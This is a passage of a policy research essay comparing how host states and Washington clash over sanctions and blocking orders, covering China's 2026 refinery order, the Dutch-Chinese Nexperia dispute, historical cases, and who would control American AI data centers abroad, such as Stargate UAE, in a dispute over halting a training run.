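The ministry can warn a company, order it to change its conduct or fine it. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) notes that the Blocking Rules give no amounts for the fines. The lawyer Zhao Deming argues in CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026) that violators also risk penalties under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, such as bans on government contracts and foreign trade.

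Zhao adds that a company does not normally violate the order by ending a contract if American sanctions have made the transaction impossible in practice. A subsidiary that depends on its American parent for software or parts could use this argument once the parent stopped supplying them. The order therefore has the same weakness as a European ban would have in the case of the International Criminal Court's email.

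Companies outside China face no fine from the ministry, but Chinese companies can sue them for losses caused by their compliance with the sanctions. Such suits can be effective. In an earlier case, a Chinese marine engineering company had finished work worth about $19.45 million when its foreign customer cited sanctions and refused to pay the last $11.86 million. The Chinese company sued in Nanjing under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and had the court seize a ship. According to Han Kun, the contract provided for arbitration abroad, but the court took the case because the harm occurred in China. The parties settled within 39 days.

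### How the order differs from the European statute

In China, the departments that assess a foreign measure also decide whether to block it, and the commerce ministry then issues the order. The European procedure is slower because the Parliament and the Council have time to object, but once the annex covers an American law, every customer can rely on the ban, as Bank Melli did. A Chinese refinery depends on the government to name it in an order, or has to bring its own case under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

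China's order is also far more targeted. The European annex blocks whole laws and regulations, such as the Treasury's Iran rules, whereas the ministry blocked particular sanctions on five refineries. Bloomberg's *China's unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026) quotes Ji Wenhua, a law professor who has advised the ministry, who wrote that the order mainly aimed to deny those sanctions legal effect in China, without more aggressive retaliation. Trivium China likewise thought Beijing had left itself room to escalate by not using the new State Council regulations. A narrow order is also easier to bargain over, because China can withdraw it if Washington takes the five refineries off the sanctions list.

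China's threat of enforcement against a foreign-owned company is more credible than Europe's, where governments have hardly ever punished a breach of the blocking statute. A company in China could lose its licenses and its access to the market, and its managers might be barred from leaving the country. Beijing has also shown it will interfere with large American deals. In late April it blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus after the companies had completed it.

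But credibility also depends on whether the government wants everyone to obey. Bloomberg reports that Beijing has often condemned American sanctions while quietly letting its largest companies comply with them. No fine under the refinery order appears to have become public. The government would lose little by making an example of an American-owned trading company, but the Chinese economy could suffer if a state-owned bank obeyed the order and lost access to the dollar.

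### What the banks and Washington did

The banks had received conflicting signals from the start. Just before the May holiday, the financial regulator told China's largest banks to pause new yuan loans to the five refineries but not to call in existing ones, according to Bloomberg's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*. The commerce ministry's order came out during the holiday, and on May 7 the banks were still waiting for further guidance.

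This advice suggests that officials wanted to protect the banks, as well as the refineries, from American penalties. The regulator gave it orally and before the order, so it does not prove that one part of the government was defying another. The banks could also defend a pause on commercial grounds, since a refinery that Washington has cut off from the dollar is a riskier borrower. Hengli's parent company had planned to arrange 235 billion yuan ($34.4 billion) of bank credit in 2026, so even a temporary pause could matter a great deal.

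In earlier disputes Beijing had directed Iranian business to the Bank of Kunlun, a smaller bank that Washington eventually sanctioned, and away from the large state banks. Other refineries did not rely on the ministry's order for protection. S&P Global reported in May that they were setting up new companies and separate bank accounts in case they were sanctioned too.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had written to two Chinese banks, which he did not name, about the risk of secondary sanctions. On May 6 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said anyone who followed the Chinese order, including a foreign bank, would risk such sanctions. A few days later the Treasury sanctioned 12 more companies and individuals over sales of Iranian oil to China (Bloomberg's *US Sanctions More Entities, Individuals Over Iran Oil Sales* (2026)).

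Washington did not carry out the larger threat. After visiting Beijing in mid-May, President Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refineries. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin (2026) from late June lists a temporary American suspension of oil sanctions on Iran. In August Washington sanctioned dozens of people and companies in China and Hong Kong but again spared the major banks, according to Free Press Journal's *US Sanctions China, Hong Kong Firms In Fresh Iran Crackdown*. Both governments have so far avoided forcing a large Chinese bank to choose which of them to obey.

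Chinese leaders do not seem to think the existing rules protect the banks enough. In June, Vice-Premier He Lifeng promised a further legal shield for the financial sector (Ma, 2026, *China vows new legal shield that could counter US sanctions*).

Much less is known about American-owned companies in China. A company that kept selling to Hengli would have good reason not to tell Washington, and one that stopped would have good reason to give Beijing a commercial explanation. Squire Patton Boggs notes that many multinationals refuse to deal with anyone on the SDN list, even where American rules do not require it. It advises them to check the nature and currency of each transaction with the five refineries before refusing it. Paying in yuan avoids American banks but not the risk of secondary sanctions.

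Two lawsuits that began before the order show the danger for American-owned banks. In July 2023 Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, sent about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil trader through two American banks, but the money never arrived. In February 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the trader as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and in May the banks told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to the Treasury's sanctions office.

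Haiyue could hardly expect an American court to penalize banks for obeying American sanctions. In February and March 2026 it sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the $40 million plus interest. The courts accepted both cases, which were still pending when Morrison Foerster described them. It is not clear that the subsidiaries should be liable, since they may have had no part in freezing the money. If the courts hold them liable anyway, Chinese companies will be able to claim assets from any American bank's subsidiary in China when the parent obeys the US government.

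### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia supplies large numbers of basic chips, such as transistors and diodes, to carmakers and industrial manufacturers. It is headquartered in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, and its parent is the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia also owned factories in China. The Netherlands was therefore the host state of Wingtech's subsidiary, and China was the host state of Nexperia's subsidiaries. Each state used its position to separate a local company from its parent.

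The United States had no American parent company to pressure here, but its export controls still contributed to the dispute. It had put Wingtech on the Entity List of foreign companies that need a license to receive American technology, and Nexperia risked coming under the same restrictions.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law. He alleged that Nexperia was improperly transferring production capacity to a foreign company owned by its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. His order let him block decisions that could harm production in Europe. According to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order*, it also barred Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. Wingtech still owned Nexperia,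 and the factories kept running.

A week later the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, went further by suspending Zhang, appointing a temporary director with a decisive vote and transferring all but one of Nexperia's shares to a trustee. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) states that the court acted independently of the minister. As in the French case of 1965, the judges relied on company law and acted at the request of people inside the company. Nexperia (2026) says it began the case to stop serious mismanagement, including a conflict of interest on Zhang's part.

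The court has not yet decided whether there was mismanagement. On February 11, 2026, it found valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been run properly, ordered an investigation and left its earlier measures in place. Zhang's lawyers had argued that he was trying to guide the company through a difficult geopolitical situation. Wingtech said it regretted not getting back all its rights as a shareholder, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026).

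### How the Chinese factories separated from headquarters

Before the dispute, about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Nexperia's European factories made wafers, the thin discs of silicon on which manufacturers build chips. Workers in Dongguan cut the wafers into chips, then packaged and tested them. Many of Nexperia's products therefore required both the European factories and the Dongguan plant.

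On October 4, 2025, four days after the minister's order, China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components. European carmakers feared they would run out of chips. The Chinese managers then told their staff to follow local instructions over those from headquarters in Nijmegen. Headquarters accused the Chinese unit of not paying for wafers on the agreed terms and stopped sending them to the Dongguan plant late that month.

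China's export ban put pressure on the Dutch government, and in November, after progress in talks with Beijing, Karremans suspended his order. The court's decision stayed in force, so the trustee kept the shares and Zhang remained suspended. The Dutch government could not settle the whole dispute even when it wanted to, because a minister has no power to reverse a court's ruling as part of a bargain.

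The Dongguan plant had buildings, machines, trained workers and Chinese customers, so its managers could keep running it without instructions from the Netherlands. They did not need a court order to take it over, because China's government could protect them by declining to enforce the headquarters' authority. Its export ban also kept headquarters from collecting the finished products. A host state can therefore separate a working factory from its parent more easily than France could replace a missing American component in 1982.

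The parent could still deprive the factory of wafers. The Chinese unit started looking for other sources in the last quarter of 2025. In August 2026, its top executive said it had reached mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the cutoff (Zhang, 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). The claim needs some caution because the executive was speaking at a product launch and the newspaper that reported it is state-owned. But Yicai Global also found that the Dongguan plant had resumed operations, and Li (2026), in *One Nexperia, two supply chains?*, described increasingly separate production in China and Europe.

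If these accounts are right, stopping the wafers gave headquarters leverage for months but not permanently. The Chinese unit benefited because several Chinese manufacturers can make wafers for basic chips. A factory that needed a component with only one supplier in the world would have been much worse off. Customers also had to accept chips from a new source, and carmakers usually test such chips at length before using them.

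Headquarters, in turn, has had to replace the Dongguan plant and is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and paying outside manufacturers. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts, effective October 1, 2025. Its one-off losses for the year were $1.18 billion, nearly three times its operating income of about $414 million before those losses.

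Nexperia's revenue fell by only 1 percent in 2025, to $2.04 billion. That figure is a poor measure of the lasting damage, because the company still had its Chinese factories for the first nine months. By mid-November 2026, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70 percent of their value that year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

### Rival courts in late 2026

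Both companies have sued at home. In May 2026 Wingtech asked a Chinese court for about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in damages from Nexperia and its executives. It sued under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, arguing that the Dutch measures discriminated against a Chinese company. It also asked that the defendants help end the Amsterdam case or hand over all of Nexperia's shares. In August a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets.

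Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese unit in the Netherlands for $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Nexperia accuses them of building a separate supply chain that competes with its own. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports that Wingtech disputes both the allegations and the sum.

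Yicai's *ST闻泰：荷兰法院驳回Nexperia B.V.关于商标侵权临时禁令的请求* (2026) summarizes Wingtech's account of a November 2 ruling by a court in The Hague. According to Wingtech, the court barred the Chinese unit from relying on a Jiangsu High Court ruling in the EU but refused to ban the unit from using Nexperia's trademarks there.

On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. The penalty for breaching most of the obligations is €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Wingtech's filing, cited in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. Dutch authorities may still be able to collect the fines from Wingtech's property in the Netherlands, of which its Nexperia shares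 are presumably the most valuable part.

Neither side can easily reunite the company. In October 2026, headquarters said it had asked for financial information about the Chinese subsidiaries and received no substantive answer (Evertiq, *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response*, 2026). The court-appointed officials argue that export controls in several countries where Nexperia operates could endanger the rest of the business if Wingtech regained control.

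The officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which it would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of everything else. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation. The officials deny that they are trying to divide Nexperia, but acknowledge that its Chinese subsidiaries are already separate in practice and under Wingtech's control.

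## When host states prevailed and when companies obeyed Washington

The Nexperia dispute was between the Netherlands, as host state, and the company's Chinese parent, so it is not evidence of how often host states defeat American orders. The table below compares disputes in which Washington and a host state wanted a company to do opposite things. A few of the companies had no American owner.

In 1974, President Nixon refused to license MLW-Worthington's $15 million sale of locomotives to Cuba, but the sale apparently went ahead. Wong writes in *The Cuban Democracy Act of 1992* that Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had threatened to end his government's relationship with the company unless Washington permitted the sale. The Nixon administration then ignored the sale, and Canada played it down.

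| Case | Host state | Host's instrument | At stake | Did the company do what the host wanted? | US response | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford of Canada, 1958 | Canada | Talks with Washington | 1,000 vehicles for China | No | Offered to consider licenses | Canada |
| Fruehauf-France, 1965 | France | Court-appointed administrator | Trailers for China | Yes | No penalty | United States |
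| Carmakers in Argentina, 1974 | Argentina | Pressure on the companies | Cars for Cuba | Yes | Licensed the sales | United States |
| MLW-Worthington, 1974 | Canada | Threat to cut ties with the company | Locomotives for Cuba | Apparently yes | Refused a license, then ignored the sale | United States |
| Dresser France, 1982 | France | Requisition | Pipeline compressors | Yes | Denial order | United States |
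| John Brown, 1982 | Britain | Directions under a blocking statute | Pipeline turbines | Yes | Denial order | United States |
| Sensor, 1982 | Netherlands | Court order to deliver | Geophones for the Soviet Union | Unclear | No known penalty | United States |
| Subsidiaries in Canada, from 1992 | Canada | Blocking order | Trade with Cuba | Some did not | Kept the ban | Neither government |
| Wal-Mart Canada, 1997 | Canada | Blocking order and a minister's warning | Cuban pyjamas | Yes, after first refusing | Considered action | Wal-Mart, to Canada |
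| Sheraton, Mexico City, 2006 | Mexico | Fine after the event | Rooms for 16 Cubans | No | Kept its policy | The hotel, to Washington |
| BAWAG, 2007 | Austria | Proceedings under the EU statute | About 100 bank accounts | Yes, after first refusing | Probably a license | BAWAG, to Austria |
| European companies in Iran, 2018 | EU states | Blocking statute | Investment and trade | Mostly no | No exemption for Total or PSA | The companies, to Washington |
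| Telekom Deutschland, 2018–23 | Germany | Court orders | Bank Melli's telephone service | Yes, under court order | No known penalty | Telekom, to the courts |
| Suppliers of the International Criminal Court, 2025–26 | Netherlands | No ban so far | Email, banking and other services | Some did not | Sanctions with temporary licenses | Unsettled |
| Companies dealing with five refineries, 2026 | China | Blocking order | Trade and bank loans | Mostly unknown | Threatened banks but spared the largest | Unsettled |

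Counting the rows would give a misleading success rate. The Iran row covers many companies, while Dresser France, John Brown and Sensor were all part of one dispute, which ended with a single American decision.

### A named transaction or a general ban

Host states were most successful when a judge or an official stepped in early enough to order a particular company to carry out a particular transaction. The French requisition concerned specific compressors, and the administrator of Fruehauf-France had a contract to complete. General bans on complying with US orders, which let a company call its refusal to trade a commercial choice, worked less well, as the exit from Iran showed. Wong reports that Canada's Justice Department was investigating 20 American subsidiaries that had stopped trading with Cuba on their parents' orders.

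Companies obeyed Washington partly because the blocking statute was weakly enforced. Tehran Bureau's *The EU's Iran-focused sanctions policy is dead in the water* describes a company that voluntarily told American authorities about its Iran-related exports. Dutch prosecutors declined to pursue the company for violating the statute.

A general ban can still succeed once someone applies it to a particular act, as a minister did with Wal-Mart's pyjamas and a court did with Bank Melli's telephone lines. A specific order can also fall short, as when China's order named five refineries but Chinese banks still had reason to hesitate. Argentina needed no formal order because Washington agreed to license the car sales.

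Single deliveries were not always easier to protect than long relationships. Dresser France's compressors and Total's Iranian gas field fit that pattern, but several other cases do not. Telekom's continuing service and the three-year Argentine car order were protected, while Ford's Canadian subsidiary refused a single order and the Cubans in Mexico City lost a short hotel stay. A long relationship seems harder to protect mainly because it gives Washington more chances to cut off something the company needs.

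### What the company needed from Americans

A company's need for American supplies, money or software explains more of the outcomes. Dresser France claimed it already had all the American technology it needed for its Soviet contract, although Appleton notes some dispute about this. John Brown had enough rotors for the turbines it shipped, and Telekom ran its own network. By contrast, Total depended on American banks, and the International Criminal Court depended on an American company's systems for its email.

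The Sheraton is an exception, because it had everything it needed to house its guests and still expelled them. A company with local goods and staff can obey the host state, but its managers may prefer to obey Washington. Telekom is a partial exception in the other direction. It obeyed the German courts despite its large American business, and it apparently escaped American penalties. If Washington licenses the transaction, as it did in Argentina, the company can obey the host state and keep its American suppliers.

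### How much the dispute mattered to Washington

Opposition from allied governments, or the prospect of it, sometimes led Washington to drop or relax its embargoes. Shagina, in *A tale of two pipelines*, argues that unexpectedly strong European resistance led the Reagan administration to drop its pipeline controls. Wong writes that in February 1975 the Ford administration, to avoid a clash with Canada, let the Canadian subsidiary of Litton Industries sell Cuba $500,000 worth of office furniture. Kaplowitz, in *El comercio a través de filiales entre los Estados Unidos y Cuba*, quotes a 1989 cable in which the State Department explained that it allowed subsidiaries to trade with Cuba because applying the embargo in other countries would lead to unproductive disputes with allies.

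Three years later those allies failed to stop a US ban on subsidiaries' trade with Cuba. Ellicott, a lawyer who advised companies on these rules, recalls in a talk, *Sovereignty and the Regulation of International Business in the Export Control Area* (1994), that President Bush had promised to veto the ban. Bill Clinton then endorsed it while campaigning in Florida, and Bush changed his mind. France's status as an ally did not save Total's project in Iran either. China, a rival, has so far persuaded Washington to spare its largest banks from sanctions, or has at least made such sanctions look too damaging to the United States. The harm Washington expects to suffer in a dispute therefore seems to matter more than whether the host state is an ally.

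Washington does not always give way when its vital security is not at stake. It did over the trailers, the pipeline and the pyjamas, but not over Cuba after the Cold War. Wong cites the Inter-American Dialogue, a group of about 100 leaders from the Americas, which concluded that Cuba was no longer a threat to the United States. Congress tightened the embargo anyway. The cases offer little evidence of what Washington would do over a vital interest, because its allies already banned most exports of direct military value. Iran's nuclear program comes closest, and Washington refused to exempt Total, but Total's dependence on American banks would probably have forced it out of Iran whatever the American aim was.

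*Provocative, but Effective* (Lee, 2023), a student paper from Dartmouth College, compares European responses to American sanctions in 1982, 1996 and 2010. Lee argues that European governments comply more when they share Washington's view of the threat and when they would lose more from defiance than they gain from trade with the target. Lee concludes that such sanctions generally win some compliance, but in the Helms-Burton case counts a European policy of promoting democracy in Cuba as a low level of compliance, even though Europe refused to join the embargo. The paper also covers governments rather than companies, and a government's resistance can be a poor guide to what companies will do. In 2018 European governments opposed the American policy on Iran while their largest companies followed it.

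### Managers and local owners

Raoul Massardy's lawsuit preserved the Fruehauf contract, and Nexperia's managers in Dongguan ran their factory without their Dutch headquarters. But Dresser France had no substantial group of local shareholders, and Wal-Mart Canada's managers gave way to a minister and Telekom's to judges. Local ownership did not guarantee resistance either. Alcan had no American parent but still refused a sale to China.

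Insiders willing to side with the host government matter most when it does not act itself, and less when its officials already know about a subsidiary's refusal and can punish it.

These conditions often occurred together, so their effects are hard to separate. The Dresser France case combined a specific order, finished goods, a determined host government and an American embargo based on foreign policy, and no one can tell from it which of them was decisive. The cases do support the narrower conclusion that host states usually prevailed when they demanded, in time, something the company could do with its own local resources.

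### Quiet compliance and quiet permission

That conclusion rests on public disputes, which are a poor sample of all the conflicts between American and local policy because a subsidiary that ignores an inquiry from Cuba makes no news. Wong names H. J. Heinz, which had ended food exports to Cuba, and Eli Lilly, which had stopped selling medicines there, among the 20 companies under investigation in Canada. Outsiders learned of these refusals because Canada had a blocking order and was looking for violations.

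Most of the trade with Cuba was in countries that receive less attention than Canada and Britain, the two that issued blocking orders in 1992. By Kaplowitz's count, 65 percent of the American subsidiaries trading with Cuba were based in Switzerland. Subsidiaries in Canada and Britain did about $56 million of business with Cuba in 1991, less than a tenth of the total that Washington had licensed, so even full compliance with both orders would have protected only a small part of the trade.

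Companies can also hide their reasons behind ordinary business decisions. A parent can assign sales in Latin America to another subsidiary, or a Canadian manager can object to the price or the customer's credit terms. Ellicott thought the Canadian government might accept such explanations to avoid a confrontation. The legal blog Conflict of Laws suggested that executives in Iran might welcome any economic pretext to leave without mentioning American sanctions. Even after the Bank Melli judgment, a case note, *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute* (2023), described how difficult it was to establish why a European company had dropped a sanctioned customer. In *Backfire*, Demarais describes how fear of secondary sanctions leads some companies to avoid even business that the sanctions allow.

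This suggests that famous cases exaggerate how often host states win. But Washington's quiet concessions are also easy to miss. *U.S. Economic Relations With Cuba* (1994), a review by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, counted 2,938 licenses for subsidiaries' trade with Cuba between 1980 and 1992, or more than 200 a year. Hardly any of them caused a public dispute. Host states that favored the trade got what they wanted without issuing an order.

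The value of that trade is uncertain. The licenses covered about $250 million a year in the 1980s and $718 million in 1991, but Kaplowitz thinks these figures are probably too high. A representative of Cargill, the grain company, told her that only 15 percent of authorized trade took place, because companies could be penalized for underestimating their sales but not for overestimating them. If that share was right for 1991, actual trade was about $110 million. The 15 percent figure is one company's estimate and could be badly wrong for others.

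Washington also avoided conflicts by writing narrower embargoes. Ellicott notes that from about 1980 most new programs, including those on Libya and Nicaragua, did not cover American-owned companies abroad. Washington still influenced these companies in the 1980s by making business in Libya, Nicaragua and South Africa look riskier, which gave cautious companies commercial reasons to do what it wanted.

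The best-known scholarly comparison, Rodman's *Sanctions Beyond Borders*, deals with larger transactions. It concludes that American sanctions are a weak and costly way to stop major multinationals from making economically important deals with banned countries. This is compatible with widespread quiet compliance, because a host government is more likely to fight for a pipeline than for a shipment of filing cabinets, and a company is more likely to risk American penalties for a large contract.

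Statistical studies of how blocking statutes affect companies' behavior are hard to find, but research on sanctions against Russia is a partial substitute. A study published by the Cato Institute, a free-market research group in Washington, found that countries imposing sanctions cut their exports of sanctioned products to Russia by 80 percent, while other countries increased theirs by 40 percent. A host state's own policy evidently makes a large difference to trade. But these totals cover exporters of every nationality, so they do not show whether American subsidiaries contributed to the increase or left the business to competitors.

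### Companies that wanted the order

When host states overrode American orders, they may sometimes have been forcing companies to do what the companies already wanted. Kaplowitz writes that Ford's Argentine subsidiary argued for trade with Cuba. The French managers of Fruehauf-France asked the court to intervene. Appleton reports that in 1982 foreign subsidiaries and licensees expected to lose up to $1.6 billion if the pipeline embargo succeeded. He also thought the evidence suggested that Dresser's American parent had supported its subsidiary's defiance.

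The description does not fit every case. Wal-Mart and BAWAG first obeyed American law, then reversed their decisions under pressure, and Telekom fought its customer through the German courts. These companies had more to fear from Washington than they stood to gain from selling pyjamas, keeping small bank accounts or honouring one telephone contract.

A host state's order can change what a company does even when the company welcomes it. Fruehauf-France's French managers wanted to fulfil its contract, but without the French court's decision the company would probably have had to cancel it. To tell whether an order made a difference, we need to know what the company would have done without that order, and the available evidence seldom settles this.

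American law gives companies a reason to hide that they want a host state to override Washington. Wong cites *United States v. Sisal Sales Corp.*, a 1927 Supreme Court case in which the defendant could not claim that Mexican legislation had compelled it to act, because it had lobbied for that legislation. Ellicott notes that an American parent breaks the law even by telling its subsidiary to go ahead with a forbidden sale. A parent that hopes the host state will order the sale is therefore safest if it says nothing or objects, so a formal protest is weak evidence that the parent wanted the sale stopped.

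## What the cases predict for American AI computing sites abroad

So far, Washington and a host government do not seem to have given conflicting orders about an AI computing site, meaning a data center with enough specialized chips to train or run advanced AI models. To predict how such a dispute would go, we need to know who holds each thing the site depends on. One company may own the building and another the chips, while a third, the operator, runs the site for a customer.

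### Who runs data centers outside the United States

The broadest public data come from Richardson and colleagues, who compiled 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. During 2024 they used an AI search tool to look for projects in each of 193 countries, and they checked every entry by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there. Few projects had public figures on their chips, so the researchers used investment size as a proxy for computing capacity.

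| Operator | Projects | Value | AI projects | AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Local, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run less than a fifth of the projects, but these account for almost half of the total value because they include many of the largest sites. The data has a serious gap, since some projects have no known operator. Excluding those projects raises the American share of the value to about 75 percent, but their operators may not follow the same pattern. Some of them were probably still being planned and had not yet chosen an operator.

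Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, Washington could claim authority over about 76 percent of the total (54 + 0.48 × 46). They warn that this may be too high, because little is publicly known about data centers in China.

The figures on supply matter more in a dispute with a host state. American companies had some role in projects that made up 93 percent of the AI value, for example as owner, funder or hardware supplier. Every AI project for which chip information was available used American designs. A locally owned and operated site can therefore still need American parts, as John Brown needed General Electric's rotors in 1982.

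The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf agreements of 2025. One project from those agreements is worth about $30 billion, a twelfth of the total value recorded in the dataset.

### Stargate UAE and Microsoft's European data centers

That project is Stargate UAE, which is under construction in Abu Dhabi. The partners' announcement, SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), says the Emirati AI company G42 will build the site, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle will operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the networking equipment. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) names Khazna, a G42 company, as the developer.

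G42 is very close to the host government. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Ownership of the chips is less clear. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's data center directory, lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. But Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported in October 2025 that Washington had approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle. G42 received its first approval the following month, so G42 and an American company could each end up owning some of the site's chips.

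On November 23, 2026, Epoch AI still listed the site's capacity as zero but projected that two buildings with 200 megawatts of power would open in December. Their chips would match the computing power of about 253,000 Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick for AI computing. The full site would have eight times as much in early 2028. The December projection could easily be wrong because it rests on a satellite image from November 2025, three months before the war with Iran began.

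The site's supply of chips depends on a rule the US Commerce Department issued in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), exporters need a license to send advanced chips to the UAE unless the recipient and all users are on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, along with their subsidiaries. It also includes G42, but only until April 6, 2027, unless the department decides otherwise. By then G42 must become an American company or apply again.

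G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which cites Bloomberg. A sale would strengthen Washington's legal claim over G42, but might not give Washington control of the site. Fruehauf of Detroit owned two thirds of its French subsidiary but could not stop it from supplying trailers bound for China.

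Microsoft's data centers in the European Union have a simpler structure. Microsoft runs them for its own cloud customers and normally owns the servers, although cloud companies rent some of their buildings from specialist landlords. European governments have no partner comparable to G42 inside these sites, so they have to rely on their laws and courts, and on Microsoft's wish to keep its European business.

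A conflict over training a new model is less likely in Europe, because Europe has much less of the equipment needed. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts the EU's share of high-performance AI computing below 5 percent, against about 75 percent for the United States. A European dispute would more likely be about service to customers, as the one at the International Criminal Court was.

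### How analysts judge the risk of host-state control

In late 2024, semiconductor researcher Konstantin Pilz warned in Transformer, an AI policy publication, that the United States has less influence over whether people use computing power responsibly when more of it is abroad. The same article described a possible remedy, supplying chips on conditions such as security standards and on-site reviews. Tim Fist, who had studied data centers' power needs, thought this could develop into an international system for governing AI.

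Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that a host government may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change its operations. The host may also gain leverage over American decisions in a crisis, because a company cannot quickly move or replace a large data center. Brookings wants governments to decide which work can go to which country, and on what terms, but does not conclude that foreign hosting is unacceptable. Google, which builds data centers abroad, funds the project through its charitable arm, though the paper hardly defends the practice.

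According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a host government can inspect, tax and regulate computers on its soil and require their owner to work with local partners, but it does not automatically control the models that a foreign company trains there. It still needs foreign chips and networking equipment, and any copy of a model it holds falls behind without updates from the developer.

They nevertheless compare a large host to a member of OPEC, the group of oil exporters. A country with even a few percent of the world's AI computing could hurt others if it credibly threatened to take that capacity offline. This is a good reason to fear a host that stops American work, but a weaker reason to fear one that continues the work against American wishes, because switching a site off takes far less skill than running it.

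Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which shares two contributors with that paper, criticizes the July rule. Washington had attached security conditions to individual export licenses, and it lost that method of control when approved companies no longer needed the licenses. The article calls G42's new access to American technology "near-unfettered", but this overstates an approval that expires after nine months. It is more convincing when it warns that the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf.

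*If Compute is the New Oil*, published by the Washington research center CSIS before the war with Iran, describes the United States and the Gulf states as mutually but unequally dependent. The United States needs Gulf energy and money to expand AI quickly, while the Gulf states need American technology to diversify their economies. The paper also describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", which would let foreign governments and companies keep data and systems in the Gulf under their own national laws. Such an arrangement would improve an American developer's legal position, but the host state that granted it could presumably withdraw it during a dispute.

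The US government evidently thinks the risk is manageable. The Commerce Department justified the July rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its status as a Major Defense Partner, its investments in the United States and its own export controls. An American export control officer also works in the country. These are fair reasons to expect help keeping chips from China, which has been Washington's main concern, but they are much weaker evidence that Abu Dhabi would accept an American order to stop a project it had paid for.

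### A hypothetical order to halt a training run

Suppose a Gulf site is structured like Stargate UAE. A local company with close ties to the government owns the building and most of the chips. An American developer is training a new model there, and an American operator runs the site through a local subsidiary. Washington orders the developer to halt the training run, perhaps because officials think the model could be dangerous. The host government orders the operator to continue.

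In a training run, thousands of chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer's engineers can direct the work from another country. They regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they can resume after a fault. The two sides would probably hold the following:

| What the run needs | Who probably holds it | When its loss would matter |
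|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | Host and local owner | Within minutes |
| Installed chips | Local owner, perhaps with American co-owners | At once |
| Local technicians | Operator's subsidiary, under the host's law | Within hours or days |
| Access credentials and encryption keys | American developer | Within minutes |
| Saved weights | Stored at the site, with the keys in American hands | At the next restart |
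| Engineers who know the model | American developer | Within hours or days |
| Software support | American suppliers | Within weeks or months |
| Spare parts and new chips | Mostly American suppliers | Within months or years |

Contracts and security arrangements could change this considerably. For example, a developer that gave its local partner a full set of keys would lose most of its advantage.

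In the first hours of a dispute, the American side has the advantage because it wants to stop a training run, which an engineer in California can do with a command. The engineer can also cancel the credentials of staff at the site and withdraw the keys to the saved weights. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 would probably let the President order this if foreigners had an interest in the project, although nobody seems to have used the act against a training run. The developer and its officers are in the United States and risk prosecution if they refuse. The host state may not hear of the order until the run has ended.

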